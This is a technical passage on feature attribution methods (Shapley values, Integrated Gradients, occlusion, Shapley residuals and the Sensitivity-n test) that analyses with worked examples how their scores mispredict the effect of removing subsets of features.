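The proof of Proposition 4 also has a gap. It relies on the claim that every nonlinear model has a pair of features whose joint removal effect differs from the sum of their single effects, so that Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 cannot both hold. The function x1² + x2² has no such pair, and neither does the three-feature OR at (1, 1, 1), which is not even additive. Removing one or two features from the OR leaves its output unchanged, so the scores (0, 0, 0) satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. They fail only Sensitivity-3, because removing all three features lowers the output by 1. The OR does have such a pair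 at (1, 1, 0), but an attribution explains one input at a time, so that pair does not rule out these scores at (1, 1, 1).

The conclusion still holds if the proof uses all subsets instead of pairs. If an attribution is exact on every subset, then by Sensitivity-1 each score equals the effect of removing that feature alone. Exactness on the larger subsets then means that the effect of removing any subset is the sum of its members' single effects, which is the definition of additivity. So if a model is not additive at an input and baseline, every possible attribution has a nonzero error on some subset, though that subset may be much larger than a pair.

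### A guarantee about complements

Completeness does provide one guarantee about subsets. Let S be the features an analyst removes and C the features that remain. The scores in S forecast the fall in output when S goes. The scores in C forecast the rise above the baseline output when only C is present. The two errors are:

error for removing S = (sum of scores in S) − [f(x) − f(x∖S)]

error for adding C = (sum of scores in C) − [f(x∖S) − f(b)]

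Adding the two lines cancels f(x∖S) and leaves the sum of all scores minus the delta. Completeness makes this difference zero, so the error for adding C is the negative of the error for removing S. If an attribution's scores don't sum to the delta, the two errors sum to the difference instead.

In the running example, the attributions are (1, 2, 2), but removing feature 2 lowers the output by 4, which is 2 more than its attribution. The attributions also overstate what features 1 and 3 produce alone by 2, since they sum to 3 and the two features produce 1.

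For a complete attribution on 20 features, removing sets of 5 from the input is the same test as adding the complementary sets of 15 to the baseline, so agreement between the two results is not extra evidence.

The identity does not relate the effect of removing a set of features to the effect of adding the same set. In the AND case, adding one key to the baseline leaves the output unchanged, but removing that key from the full input lowers the output by 1.

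### How small the errors can be

The complement identity puts a lower limit on the worst error of any complete attribution. To avoid all subset errors, the score of feature i would have to equal both the fall in output when only i is removed from the input and the rise when only i is added to the baseline. If the score differs from the rise, the forecast for removing all the other features is wrong by the same amount, with the opposite sign. If the fall and the rise differ by D, the score must differ from one of them by at least D/2, so at least one subset error is D/2 or more.

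For feature 2 in the running example, the fall is 4 and the rise is 0, so every complete attribution has a subset error of at least 2. The attribution (1, 2, 2) reaches this limit, as its largest subset error is exactly 2. The incomplete attribution (1, 8/3, 8/3) sums to 19/3 instead of 5, but none of its subset errors exceeds 4/3.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a worst-case result for any class of simple models used to explain a complicated one. It defines the distance between the complicated model and the class as the largest error of the best simple model. Even if an explanation is accurate on one set of perturbations, there is another set on which its largest error is at least that distance. The proof uses perturbations that reach the input where the explanation's error is largest.

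*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies the total error over all subsets instead of the largest error on any one subset. The paper is about networks whose output is a sum of contributions from features or groups of features, but the calculation applies to any list of scores. It uses the product of d features, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, which is the AND rule with d keys. For each subset, the paper computes the absolute error in predicting the effect of removing that subset, and it uses linear programming to find the smallest total error possible with any scores. It solves this problem numerically for up to 20 features and fits an exponential curve to the results, but leaves exponential growth as a conjecture.

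For this function, an exact formula settles the conjecture. All features play the same role, and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so replacing every score by the average score never increases it. The search therefore reduces to finding one number, and the best choice gives

smallest total error = C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 1

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The smallest total is 2 for three features and 184,755 for twenty, close to the 185,000 or so on the fitted curve. The formula grows almost as fast as 2^d, so the growth is indeed exponential.

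Requiring completeness raises the smallest total to 2^(d−1) − 1, which is 3 for three features and 524,287 for twenty. Every complete attribution without negative scores has this total, so the three-feature scores (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) do equally well by this measure.

These are sums over 2^d subsets, so much of their growth comes from the number of subsets. With 20 features and an output of 1, requiring the scores to sum to the right total (completeness) nearly triples the smallest possible average error per subset, from about 0.18 to 0.50. Without that requirement, the best scores are 1/10 each, which sum to 2.

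You et al. also consider adding features to the baseline. For the product, giving every feature a score of zero yields a total error of only 1, because the output is zero unless every feature is present. But these scores explain none of the output. If completeness is required, the complement identity makes the total error for adding features equal to the total for removing them, which is at least 2^(d−1) − 1.

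Their other example is a sum of two overlapping products. The features are split into three equal blocks, and one product covers the first two blocks while the other covers the last two. The numerical minimum for adding features again appears to grow exponentially, which they again leave as a conjecture. Setting every score to zero gives a total error of 2^(d/3+1). For 18 features that is 128, spread over 262,144 subsets, or less than 0.0005 per subset. The average is so small because almost every subset lacks at least one feature from each product, so predicting zero is nearly always right. The total error can therefore grow while the average stays tiny, even if the explanation is useless for the subsets that matter.

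The errors analyzed by You et al. come from the products in the function and would be the same if the features were statistically independent. The paper attributes the errors to correlated features, but its bounds do not depend on any data distribution.

### Why more axioms do not settle it

Researchers usually narrow down the complete attributions by adding axioms. *Shapley Sets* (2023) lists the four that single out the Shapley value: completeness, dummy, symmetry and additivity. Dummy, also called Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for features with no effect. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable features. Additivity requires that a feature's score for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each function.

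In the running example, these axioms allow only one answer. Additivity lets the analyst treat x1 and 4·x2·x3 separately. Dummy and completeness then assign the 1 from the first term to feature 1 and the 4 from the second term to features 2 and 3 together. Symmetry divides the 4 equally because the two features are interchangeable, regardless of what happens when one of them is missing. The result is (1, 2, 2), which is still wrong by 2 on four of the seven subsets.

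*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that the Shapley value is unique only under all of the theorem's axioms together. Dropping any one of the three axioms the paper discusses allows other attributions. The paper accepts that the additivity axiom makes sense for additive models but finds the resulting scores uninformative for other models. The uniqueness also depends on how the output is defined when some features are missing. Sarpong and Commey note that Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem assumes a fixed rule for this, so it does not help in choosing the rule.

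Integrated Gradients shows how much freedom such axioms can leave. Using a theorem from cost sharing, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Linearity extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums of models, and implementation invariance means that the scores depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it. The theorem assumes that the routes never turn back, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim fails under that assumption. In cost sharing, costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores have to be allowed, and the axioms then admit routes that double back.

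Let the model be x1·x2, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Suppose the route from baseline to input first makes a full lap of the unit square, going right, up, left and down, and then goes right and up to the input. The output stays at zero along the bottom and left edges. Moving up the right edge raises the output by 1, which is credited to x2, and the route does this twice. Moving left along the top edge lowers the output by 1, which is credited to x1. The scores are therefore (−1, 2). They sum to the delta of 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x1 gets a negative score even though increasing x1 never lowers the output anywhere on the square. Each extra lap lowers x1's score by 1 and raises x2's by 1.

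Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls along any path that moves each feature from baseline to input without reversing. For sufficiently smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages of path methods that use such paths. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value belong to this family. In the running example, the family consists of the attributions (1, s, 4 − s) with s from 0 to 4. The error is s − 4 for removing feature 2 and −s for removing feature 3, so no attribution in the family is correct for both removals.

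*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives several sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set starts from methods that use a single route without turning back. It requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged, and that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. Another includes proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. A third includes the condition that if the output rises at least as steeply with one feature as with another throughout the relevant region, the first feature must get at least as high a score per unit of change. None of these conditions refers to the output after a subset of features is removed.

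The remaining set of axioms specifies how to divide a product of powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a function that multiplies the 100th power of the change in x1 by the change in x2. If both features rise by 2 from the baseline, the output changes by 2^101. The Shapley value gives each feature half of that change. Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of it and x2 1/101, in proportion to the number of times each appears as a factor. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal division naive and consider the Integrated Gradients division equitable.

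Neither the Shapley value nor Integrated Gradients is better at predicting the effect of removing a feature. Returning either feature to its baseline makes the product zero, so each has a removal effect of 2^101. The Shapley value understates both effects by half. Integrated Gradients attributes nearly the full effect to x1 but almost none of it to x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they suggest using the more specialised axioms to choose a method for each context.

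*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the usual axioms are too restrictive. It shows that completeness and dummy determine the scores of any function that depends on only one feature, because that feature must get the whole change. If a method also satisfies linearity, its score for each feature is the model's partial derivative at a chosen point times the change in that feature, plus the method's attribution to that feature for a remainder that reflects the model's curvature. If the model is linear, the remainder is zero and all such methods agree.

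They also limit the size of the remainder's attribution to L·d·M/2, where M measures the model's greatest curvature and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. This limit is not very informative for the running example, where M is 4 and L must be at least 2 for any complete method that satisfies dummy. The limit is then at least 12, more than twice the delta.

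For Integrated Gradients, no finite L exists. One example is sin(k·(x1 − x2)) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is zero along the straight line between these points, but the partial derivatives there are k and −k, so the scores are (k, −k). With k = 1,000, the scores are 1,000 and −1,000, which sum to the delta of zero. Yet the model's output always stays between −1 and 1, and removing either feature changes it by less than 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more broadly that, for any complete and linear method, a model's additive behaviour near the input places no limit on the scores.

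Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version for two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. For x1 + x2 at (1, 1), this gives each feature a score of 1.5. With a baseline of zeros, removing either feature lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the scores are wrong for every subset. Requiring completeness and dummy as well as linearity would give each feature a score of 1, which is correct for every subset.

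## How interactions between features cause the subset errors

In the running example, every subset error of the attribution (1, 2, 2) comes from the product 4·x2·x3. Removing feature 2 removes the whole product, but the score of feature 2 includes only half of it. The same explanation works for other models if we first split the output into parts that each require all the features in a particular set to be present.

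### Interaction terms

As before, let v(T) be the output when the features in T have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The interaction term m(S) is the part of v(S) that the smaller sets inside S do not account for. For a pair it is

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(none)

and for any set S it is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

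Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, use its other name, the Möbius transform, and give the formula that reverses it:

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all subsets T of S

So the output on any mix of input and baseline values is the baseline output plus the terms for every set whose members are all present. The running example has only two nonzero terms, 1 for {1} and 4 for {2, 3}. With features 1 and 2 present, only the term for {1} counts, and the output is 1. With all three present, both terms count, and the output is 1 + 4 = 5.

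Terms can be negative. If any of three keys opens a door, the term is 1 for each key, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three, because any key after the first adds nothing. At a given input and baseline, a model is additive exactly when every term with two or more features is zero.

An interaction in the function does not produce a nonzero term at every input. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses a definition in which two features interact if the function is not a sum of one function of each. ReLU(x1 + x2) has an interaction by this definition, although it contains no product. With a baseline of zeros, its pair term is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 at the input (1, −1) but 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 at (1, 1), so the model is additive for the second input but not for the first.

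### The errors of Shapley values and occlusion

Removing a subset S eliminates every term that has at least one feature in S, so

r(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all T that share a feature with S

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its features. A term enters the output when the last of its features switches on, and in a random order each of them is equally likely to come last. The scores in S therefore include only the fraction of the term that belongs to features in S, and the subset error is the missing fraction:

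Shapley: e(S) = −Σ m(T) · (number of features of T outside S) / (number of features of T)

Occlusion gives every feature the full value of every term it belongs to. If a term has three features in S, the scores in S count it three times, which is twice too often:

Occlusion: e(S) = Σ m(T) · (number of features of T in S − 1)

Both sums run over the terms that share a feature with S. In the running example, features 2 and 3 share a term with value 4. Removing S = {2} leaves one of the term's two features outside S, so the Shapley error is −4 · 1/2 = −2. Removing S = {2, 3} removes both features, so the Shapley error is 0, but occlusion counts the term twice and has an error of 4.

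| Features removed | Removal effect | Shapley error | Occlusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Both methods correctly predict the effect of removing feature 1. For every other subset, exactly one of them is wrong, but only because no term has more than two features. With a three-feature term, they can both be wrong. If the term equals 1 and the analyst removes two of its features, the output falls by 1, but the Shapley scores predict a fall of 2/3 and occlusion predicts a fall of 2.

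The formulas also show that Shapley scores understate the effect of a removal when the terms connecting the removed features to the remaining ones are positive, and overstate it when those terms are negative, as with the door. Terms of opposite sign can cancel. For 2·x1·x2 − 2·x1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley scores are (0, 1, −1). The score of feature 1 is correct because removing it leaves the output at 0. Removing feature 2 lowers the output by 2, although its score is 1.

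### Integrated Gradients and the Taylor expansion

Methods that satisfy completeness can divide the same term differently, as they did for the product with a 100th power. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the function x1²·x2 has only one term, which belongs to the pair and equals 1. The Shapley value splits it into (1/2, 1/2), and Integrated Gradients splits it into (2/3, 1/3). Removing either feature lowers the output by 1. The Shapley scores are each less than this drop by 1/2, and the Integrated Gradients scores are less by 1/3 and 2/3.

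A general rule for this split appears in the work of Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They write the model as a Taylor expansion around the baseline, a sum of constants multiplied by powers of the features' changes from their baseline values. Each Taylor term belongs to the set of features that appear in it. Adding up all the Taylor terms that belong to the same set gives that set's interaction term. Integrated Gradients divides each Taylor term in proportion to the exponents, so x1 gets two thirds of x1²·x2. Its subset error is therefore

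Integrated Gradients: e(S) = −Σ (Taylor term) · (share of its exponents outside S)

summed over the Taylor terms that contain a feature in S.

The expansion starts from the baseline, so changing the baseline can change how Integrated Gradients splits the pair term between the features. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives the scores of both methods for x1·x2² with any baseline. At the input (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the pair term is 8, and Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of it to x2. With a baseline of (1, 1), the pair term is 3, and x2 gets 5/3, or about 56% of it. The Shapley value divides the pair term equally in both cases.

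Integrated Gradients also has a source of error that interaction terms cannot reveal. It produced the scores (0, 2) for an additive model earlier, and a milder version of that model shows how:

f = x1 + x2 + x1·(1 − x1)·x2

At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the pair term is again zero. The last part of f, x1·x2 − x1²·x2, consists of two Taylor terms that cancel at this point, but Integrated Gradients divides them differently between the features. It gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first term and (−2/3, −1/3) for the second. The total scores are therefore (5/6, 7/6), although removing either feature lowers the output by 1. Multiplying the last part by a constant c changes the scores to (1 − c/6, 1 + c/6). The earlier example had c = 6. With c = 60, the scores would be (−9, 11), and removing either feature would still lower the output by 1.

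The error comes from points that removal tests don't evaluate. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that Shapley values with a single baseline depend only on the outputs at the corners of a cube, where each feature has either its input or its baseline value. Integrated Gradients depends on the gradients along the whole line between two of those corners. At the midpoint of the line, the last part of f is 1/8.

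It is less clear how much this matters in trained networks. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five features. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores on the true function. Their scores differed on the fitted networks at the 100 inputs tested, so the networks must have learned behaviour that the true function lacks. Feng and colleagues did not consider the differences substantial. Even if the methods agree closely, their subset errors may be large, as in the running example.

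### How far the Taylor account goes

Deng and colleagues extend this description to fourteen methods, which differ in how much of each Taylor term they give to each feature. One of their examples is a classifier that recognises a study room by the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). Occlusion gives the book 5, the effect of removing it. The Shapley value gives it 3 plus a third of the 2, or about 3.67. Some methods also give part of a term to features that do not appear in it. Occluding an image patch by patch does this, because every pixel in a patch gets the effect of the whole patch. LRP-αβ, the variant of LRP that handles positive and negative activations separately, also does this.

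Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging an attribution method. It should cover nearly all of the expansion, give no part of a term to features unrelated to that term, and distribute each term exactly once. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three, while occlusion fails the last. A method that satisfies all three can still mispredict the effect of removing a feature. In the running example, the Shapley scores are wrong about the effect of removing feature 2, while occlusion is right. Deng and colleagues did find that methods satisfying all three principles usually had smaller errors when predicting the effect of removing square patches from images of handwritten digits. They add that a low error on this test does not show that a method divides the terms faithfully.

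They also checked how well their formulas reproduce the actual scores, using only first- and second-order Taylor terms. For quadratic models trained on the digits, the average discrepancy was at most 0.16%. For a small network with sigmoid activations, it was 0.82% for Integrated Gradients, 1.18% for the Shapley value and 2.46% for occlusion. However, the baselines were the inputs with random noise added. An expansion cut off at second order is most accurate over short distances, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy for a distant baseline such as a black image.

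According to Deng and colleagues, gradient times input keeps only a feature's own first-order Taylor term, but their expansion uses derivatives at the baseline, and the method uses the gradient at the input. In the running example, gradient times input gives (1, 4, 4), while the first-order terms at the zero baseline are (1, 0, 0).

ReLU networks are another difficulty, because a Taylor expansion requires a smooth function. Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning about a smooth approximation instead. Feng and colleagues point out that ReLU networks naturally produce functions like max(x1, x2). At (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, this function has terms of 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the pair. The Shapley value still divides the pair's term equally, giving (1.5, 0.5), while Integrated Gradients puts the whole −1 on x2, giving (2, 0). The function has no Taylor expansion at the baseline, so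 there are no exponents to use to predict how Integrated Gradients will split the term.

A user who knows something about the model's formula can use the Taylor account to predict where errors will be large. Integrated Gradients most understates the effect of removing a feature that has a low exponent in a large positive term. With occlusion, errors can be large when several features of the same term are removed together. A user who can only run the model needs a way to measure the interactions from its outputs.

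### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) presents one such measure. It begins with two models, x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3, which have the same Shapley scores of (1, 1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1). The residuals distinguish the models by measuring how much each feature's contribution depends on which other features are present.

Picture each subset of features as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two subsets that differ by one feature. Label each edge with the change in output when that feature is added. If feature i does not interact with any other feature, every edge that adds i has the same label. The calculation for feature i then has four steps:

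1. Keep the labels on the edges that add i and set all other labels to zero.
2. Find the function on the corners whose changes along the edges come closest to these labels, in the sense of least squares.
3. Subtract its value at the corner with no features from its value at the corner with all of them. The result is the Shapley value of i.
4. Subtract the function's changes from the labels, edge by edge. The list of differences is the residual.

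In the running example, the edges that add feature 2 are labelled 0 if feature 3 is absent and 4 if it is present. The closest function changes by 1 along the former and 3 along the latter, which leaves residuals of −1 and 1. The residual is also 1 or −1 on the edges that add feature 3, and zero on those that add feature 1. The residual of feature 2 therefore has eight entries of size 1 and a length of √8, or 2.83. Kumar and colleagues divide this length by the length of the list of labels from step 1, here 5.66, to get a scaled residual of 0.5. Feature 1 has a residual of zero.

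The residual of a group is the sum of its members' residuals. It is zero exactly when no interaction term connects a feature in the group to one outside it. The residuals of features 2 and 3 cancel, which is consistent with the Shapley scores being right for that pair.

The residual also limits the size of the subset error. Along any route that first adds all the features outside S and then those in S, the labels for S sum to its removal effect, and the changes in the fitted functions sum to the total of its Shapley scores. The residual entries along the route therefore sum to −e(S). For feature 2, the residual entries are 1 for adding feature 3 first and 1 for then adding feature 2. They sum to 2, which matches the error of −2. A route has n edges, so the size of the subset error is at most √n times the length of the residual. This limit is 4.9 for feature 2.

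A short residual therefore guarantees a small error for that feature or group, but a long one means only that the error may be large. In the example 2·x1·x2 − 2·x1·x3, feature 1 has a nonzero residual because it interacts with both other features, yet its score is exactly right. The guarantee applies to the residual's unscaled length, not the scaled length that Kumar and colleagues report.

Their main experiment used a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. They represented an absent feature by averaging over 50 rows of data instead of using a single baseline. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the four outputs were:

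| Features known | Predicted probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| light | 0.40 |
| both | 0.01 |

Knowing the light level raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value averages these to −0.04, which makes the light level look almost irrelevant. But removing it from the full input raises the prediction from 0.01 to 0.25. The subset error and the length of the residual are both 0.20. Dividing the residual's length by the length of the label list gives a scaled residual of about 0.69, a clear sign that the Shapley value leaves out information about the light level's effect.

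Residuals can be large even for a linear model if the value that replaces a missing feature depends on the other features, because correlations in the data then create interactions that the model itself lacks. Kumar and colleagues consider x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1), where both features have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of α. They replace a missing feature by its expected value given the other one. The Shapley scores become 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α. With α = 0.5, the first feature's score is 1.5, but removing that feature lowers the output by only 0.5 because the second feature partly predicts it.

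The main obstacle is that exact residuals require the model's output for every subset of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues leave approximations to future work, along with the question of whether residuals help people make better decisions. An analyst who has all those outputs can also calculate every subset error directly, so the advantage of residuals is that they condense those errors into one warning per feature.

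### A cheaper test for pairs

With more features, an analyst can still look for interactions between pairs. ArchDetect, the detection method of Tsang and colleagues, calculates the four-output difference from the start of this section twice for each pair, once with all other features at their baseline values and once with them at their input values. It divides each difference by the distances between the pair's input and baseline values, then squares the two results and averages them. For 20 features, this requires running the model on 422 inputs, compared with 1,048,576 to test every subset.

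The raw differences are more useful than the averaged squares for predicting subset errors. The difference equals the pair's interaction term when the other features are at baseline, and occlusion's subset error for removing the pair when they are at their input values. If no term has more than two features, every Shapley error is minus half the sum of the pair terms that connect a removed feature to a remaining one. If the two differences for a pair are unequal, the model must have terms with more than two features, and this formula no longer works.

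But agreement does not rule out larger terms. Tsang and colleagues leave out contexts that mix input and baseline values among the other features, because they assume such mixtures rarely create interactions of their own. Suppose a model has four interchangeable features and outputs 0 when at most two are present, 1 when three are present and 2 when all four are. Both differences are zero for every pair, so ArchDetect finds no interaction. Removing one feature lowers the output by 1 and removing two lowers it by 2, as in an additive model, but removing three also lowers it by only 2. The Shapley scores are 1/2 each, and they give the wrong change in output for every subset except the full set.

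## Testing subsets with Sensitivity-n

To check whether scores predict the effect of removing features, an analyst can remove some features and compare the change in output with the sum of their scores. Testing every subset takes too many runs of the model once there are more than about 20 features, so Ancona and colleagues introduced a test that samples subsets of one size at a time. The test is called Sensitivity-n, as is the exact property of zero subset error at size n. Attributions cannot have that property for most models, so the test measures how closely the sums of the scores follow the removal effects.

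### How the test works

1. Compute the attribution for one input, with a fixed output and baseline.
2. Choose a subset size n.
3. Draw 100 random subsets of n features, giving every feature the same chance of selection.
4. For each subset, set its features to their baseline values, run the model and record the fall in output. Also add up the subset's scores.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 falls. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship.
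6. Do the same for other inputs and average the correlations.
7. Repeat for other values of n and plot the average against n.

Ancona and colleagues averaged over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features.

The running example has so few subsets that an analyst can use all of them. For the attribution (1, 2, 2), they are:

| n | Features removed | Sum of scores | Fall in output |
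|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |

At n = 1 the correlation is 1, even though two of the three scores are half the effect of removing the feature. At n = 2 it is −1, because removing the pair with the highest total score lowers the output least. This happens even though the scores of all three features sum exactly to the delta. The correlations are this extreme because features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, which leaves only two distinct points at each subset size. With more features, the correlation is usually between these two values.

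### The original experiments

The test grew out of a difference between two heatmaps. Ancona and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid units to recognise handwritten digits and asked why it classified one image as a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. How sensible a heatmap looks to a person is not evidence of what the network uses. The Integrated Gradients map looks more sensible here because an empty middle is a good clue that a digit is a zero.

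They therefore removed pixels one at a time in the order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and recorded the output after each removal. The output changed faster at first in occlusion's order, but after about 20 of the 784 pixels had been removed, the order given by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They explain that removing a single pixel in the middle has little effect while its neighbours are still there, but removing several together lowers the output. Occlusion likewise gives each key a score of zero in the example of the door that opens with any of three keys.

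The choice of baseline also affected the results. Pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, and Ancona and colleagues removed a pixel by setting it to 0, a medium grey. Removing a pixel from the empty middle therefore painted a grey dot there. With a baseline of −1, the background pixels would already have been at the baseline, so both methods would have given them scores of zero.

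The main experiments covered four datasets. For the MNIST digits, Ancona and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each in four versions with different activation functions. They used a small convolutional network for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and the much larger Inception V3 for ordinary photographs. They trained a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM to tell favourable IMDB film reviews from unfavourable ones. They removed a pixel's three colour values as a unit, and did the same with all the numbers that encode a word.

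Occlusion was best for the smallest subsets. Its correlation is 1 at n = 1 by construction. The correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, but on the simpler models it was still fairly high for medium-sized subsets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. DeepLIFT needed less computation than Integrated Gradients and its results were very close, except on the LSTM, whose gates multiply signals together. ε-LRP failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus units because it multiplies by the ratio of a unit's output to its input. For a sigmoid with an input of 0.01, this ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25.

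On the shallow IMDB network, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues conclude that each word contributed to this network's output almost independently of its context. Their theory predicts that the methods coincide in this linear case. The LSTM had the same accuracy on the reviews, 87.3%, but the methods did not agree on it, so a model's accuracy does not show whether its attribution scores will add up over subsets.

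These results are for networks from 2017, and the methods may rank differently on other models. The dependence on subset size is more general, because it follows from how interaction terms contribute to the effect of removing features.

### Why the best method changes with n

Consider a model with N features and no interaction terms that involve more than two of them. At subset size n, no scores correlate better with the removal effects than

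aᵢ = r({i}) − (n − 1)/(N − 2) · (sum of the pair terms that contain i)

This comes from fitting the scores by least squares to the effects of removing each subset of size n. When a subset contains both features of a pair, the sum of their single removal effects counts the pair's term twice. Larger subsets contain both features more often, so the scores have to leave out more of that term.

At n = 1, the formula gives occlusion. At n = N/2, it leaves out half of each pair term, which gives the Shapley value. At n = N − 1, it leaves out the pair terms and gives the effect of adding each feature alone to the baseline. If the pair terms are simple products, as in the running example, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value. Occlusion should then do best on small subsets and Integrated Gradients on medium-sized ones. Trained networks also have interactions among more than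 two features, but Ancona and colleagues still found this pattern.

Adding a fourth feature with no effect to the running example makes N/2 a whole number:

| Attribution | Scores | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 4, 4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.40 |
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients | (1, 2, 2, 0) | 0.97 | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| Each feature added alone to the baseline | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.40 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

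Each row has the highest correlation in one column. The correlation at a middle value of n alone would slightly favour the Shapley value, but it would not show that the Shapley scores correlate almost perfectly with the change in output at n = 1 but negatively at n = 3.

### Choosing subset sizes

Small values of n test the scores on inputs close to the original, and large values test them on inputs close to the baseline. Removing sets of n features from the input gives the same correlation as adding the complementary sets to the baseline, even for scores that do not satisfy completeness, because switching from one to the other subtracts every sum of scores from one constant and every change in output from another.

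The best n is the subset size that matters for the decision. If a clinic wants to know what happens when 3 of 20 measurements are missing, the relevant correlation is the one at n = 3, not n = 10. A curve of the correlation across all values of n is more useful for comparing methods in general.

Random subsets may still be the wrong kind to test. In an image with 784 pixels, a random set of 20 contains a given pair of neighbouring pixels only about once in 1,600 draws. The test therefore measures the effect of removing scattered pixels and provides almost no information about the effect of removing a whole object. Ancona and colleagues drew features uniformly because they assumed no prior knowledge of how the features are related, which also lets the test work on data other than images.

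### How many subsets and inputs

The standard error of a correlation r estimated from m subsets is about (1 − r²)/√m. With 100 subsets and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.075, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Two methods with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55 on one input may therefore differ only by chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,400 subsets. Using the same subsets for both methods also helps, because neither is tested on an easier sample and the analyst has to run the model only once per subset.

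Averaging over 1,000 inputs reduces this error to about 0.002, so 100 subsets are ample for judging a method on a whole dataset. But the average is a poor guide to any one explanation. An average of 0.5 could mean that every input has a correlation of 0.5, or that half have a correlation of 1 and the other half 0. Someone who relies on the scores for one loan application or one scan needs the correlation for that input, with enough subsets to estimate it well.

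### Pixels or segments

Removing a few scattered pixels from a large photograph barely affects the model's output, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Seg-Sensitivity-n, a version of the test that divides the image into segments, such as patches of similar colour, and removes random sets of them.

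To compare the two versions, they ran each 100 times on the same 256 images. For each image, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the square of the average result by the variance of the results. The segment version had a much higher ratio on three datasets of large photographs and a slightly higher one on datasets of small images. On the large photographs, it also ranked the attribution methods more consistently from one image to the next.

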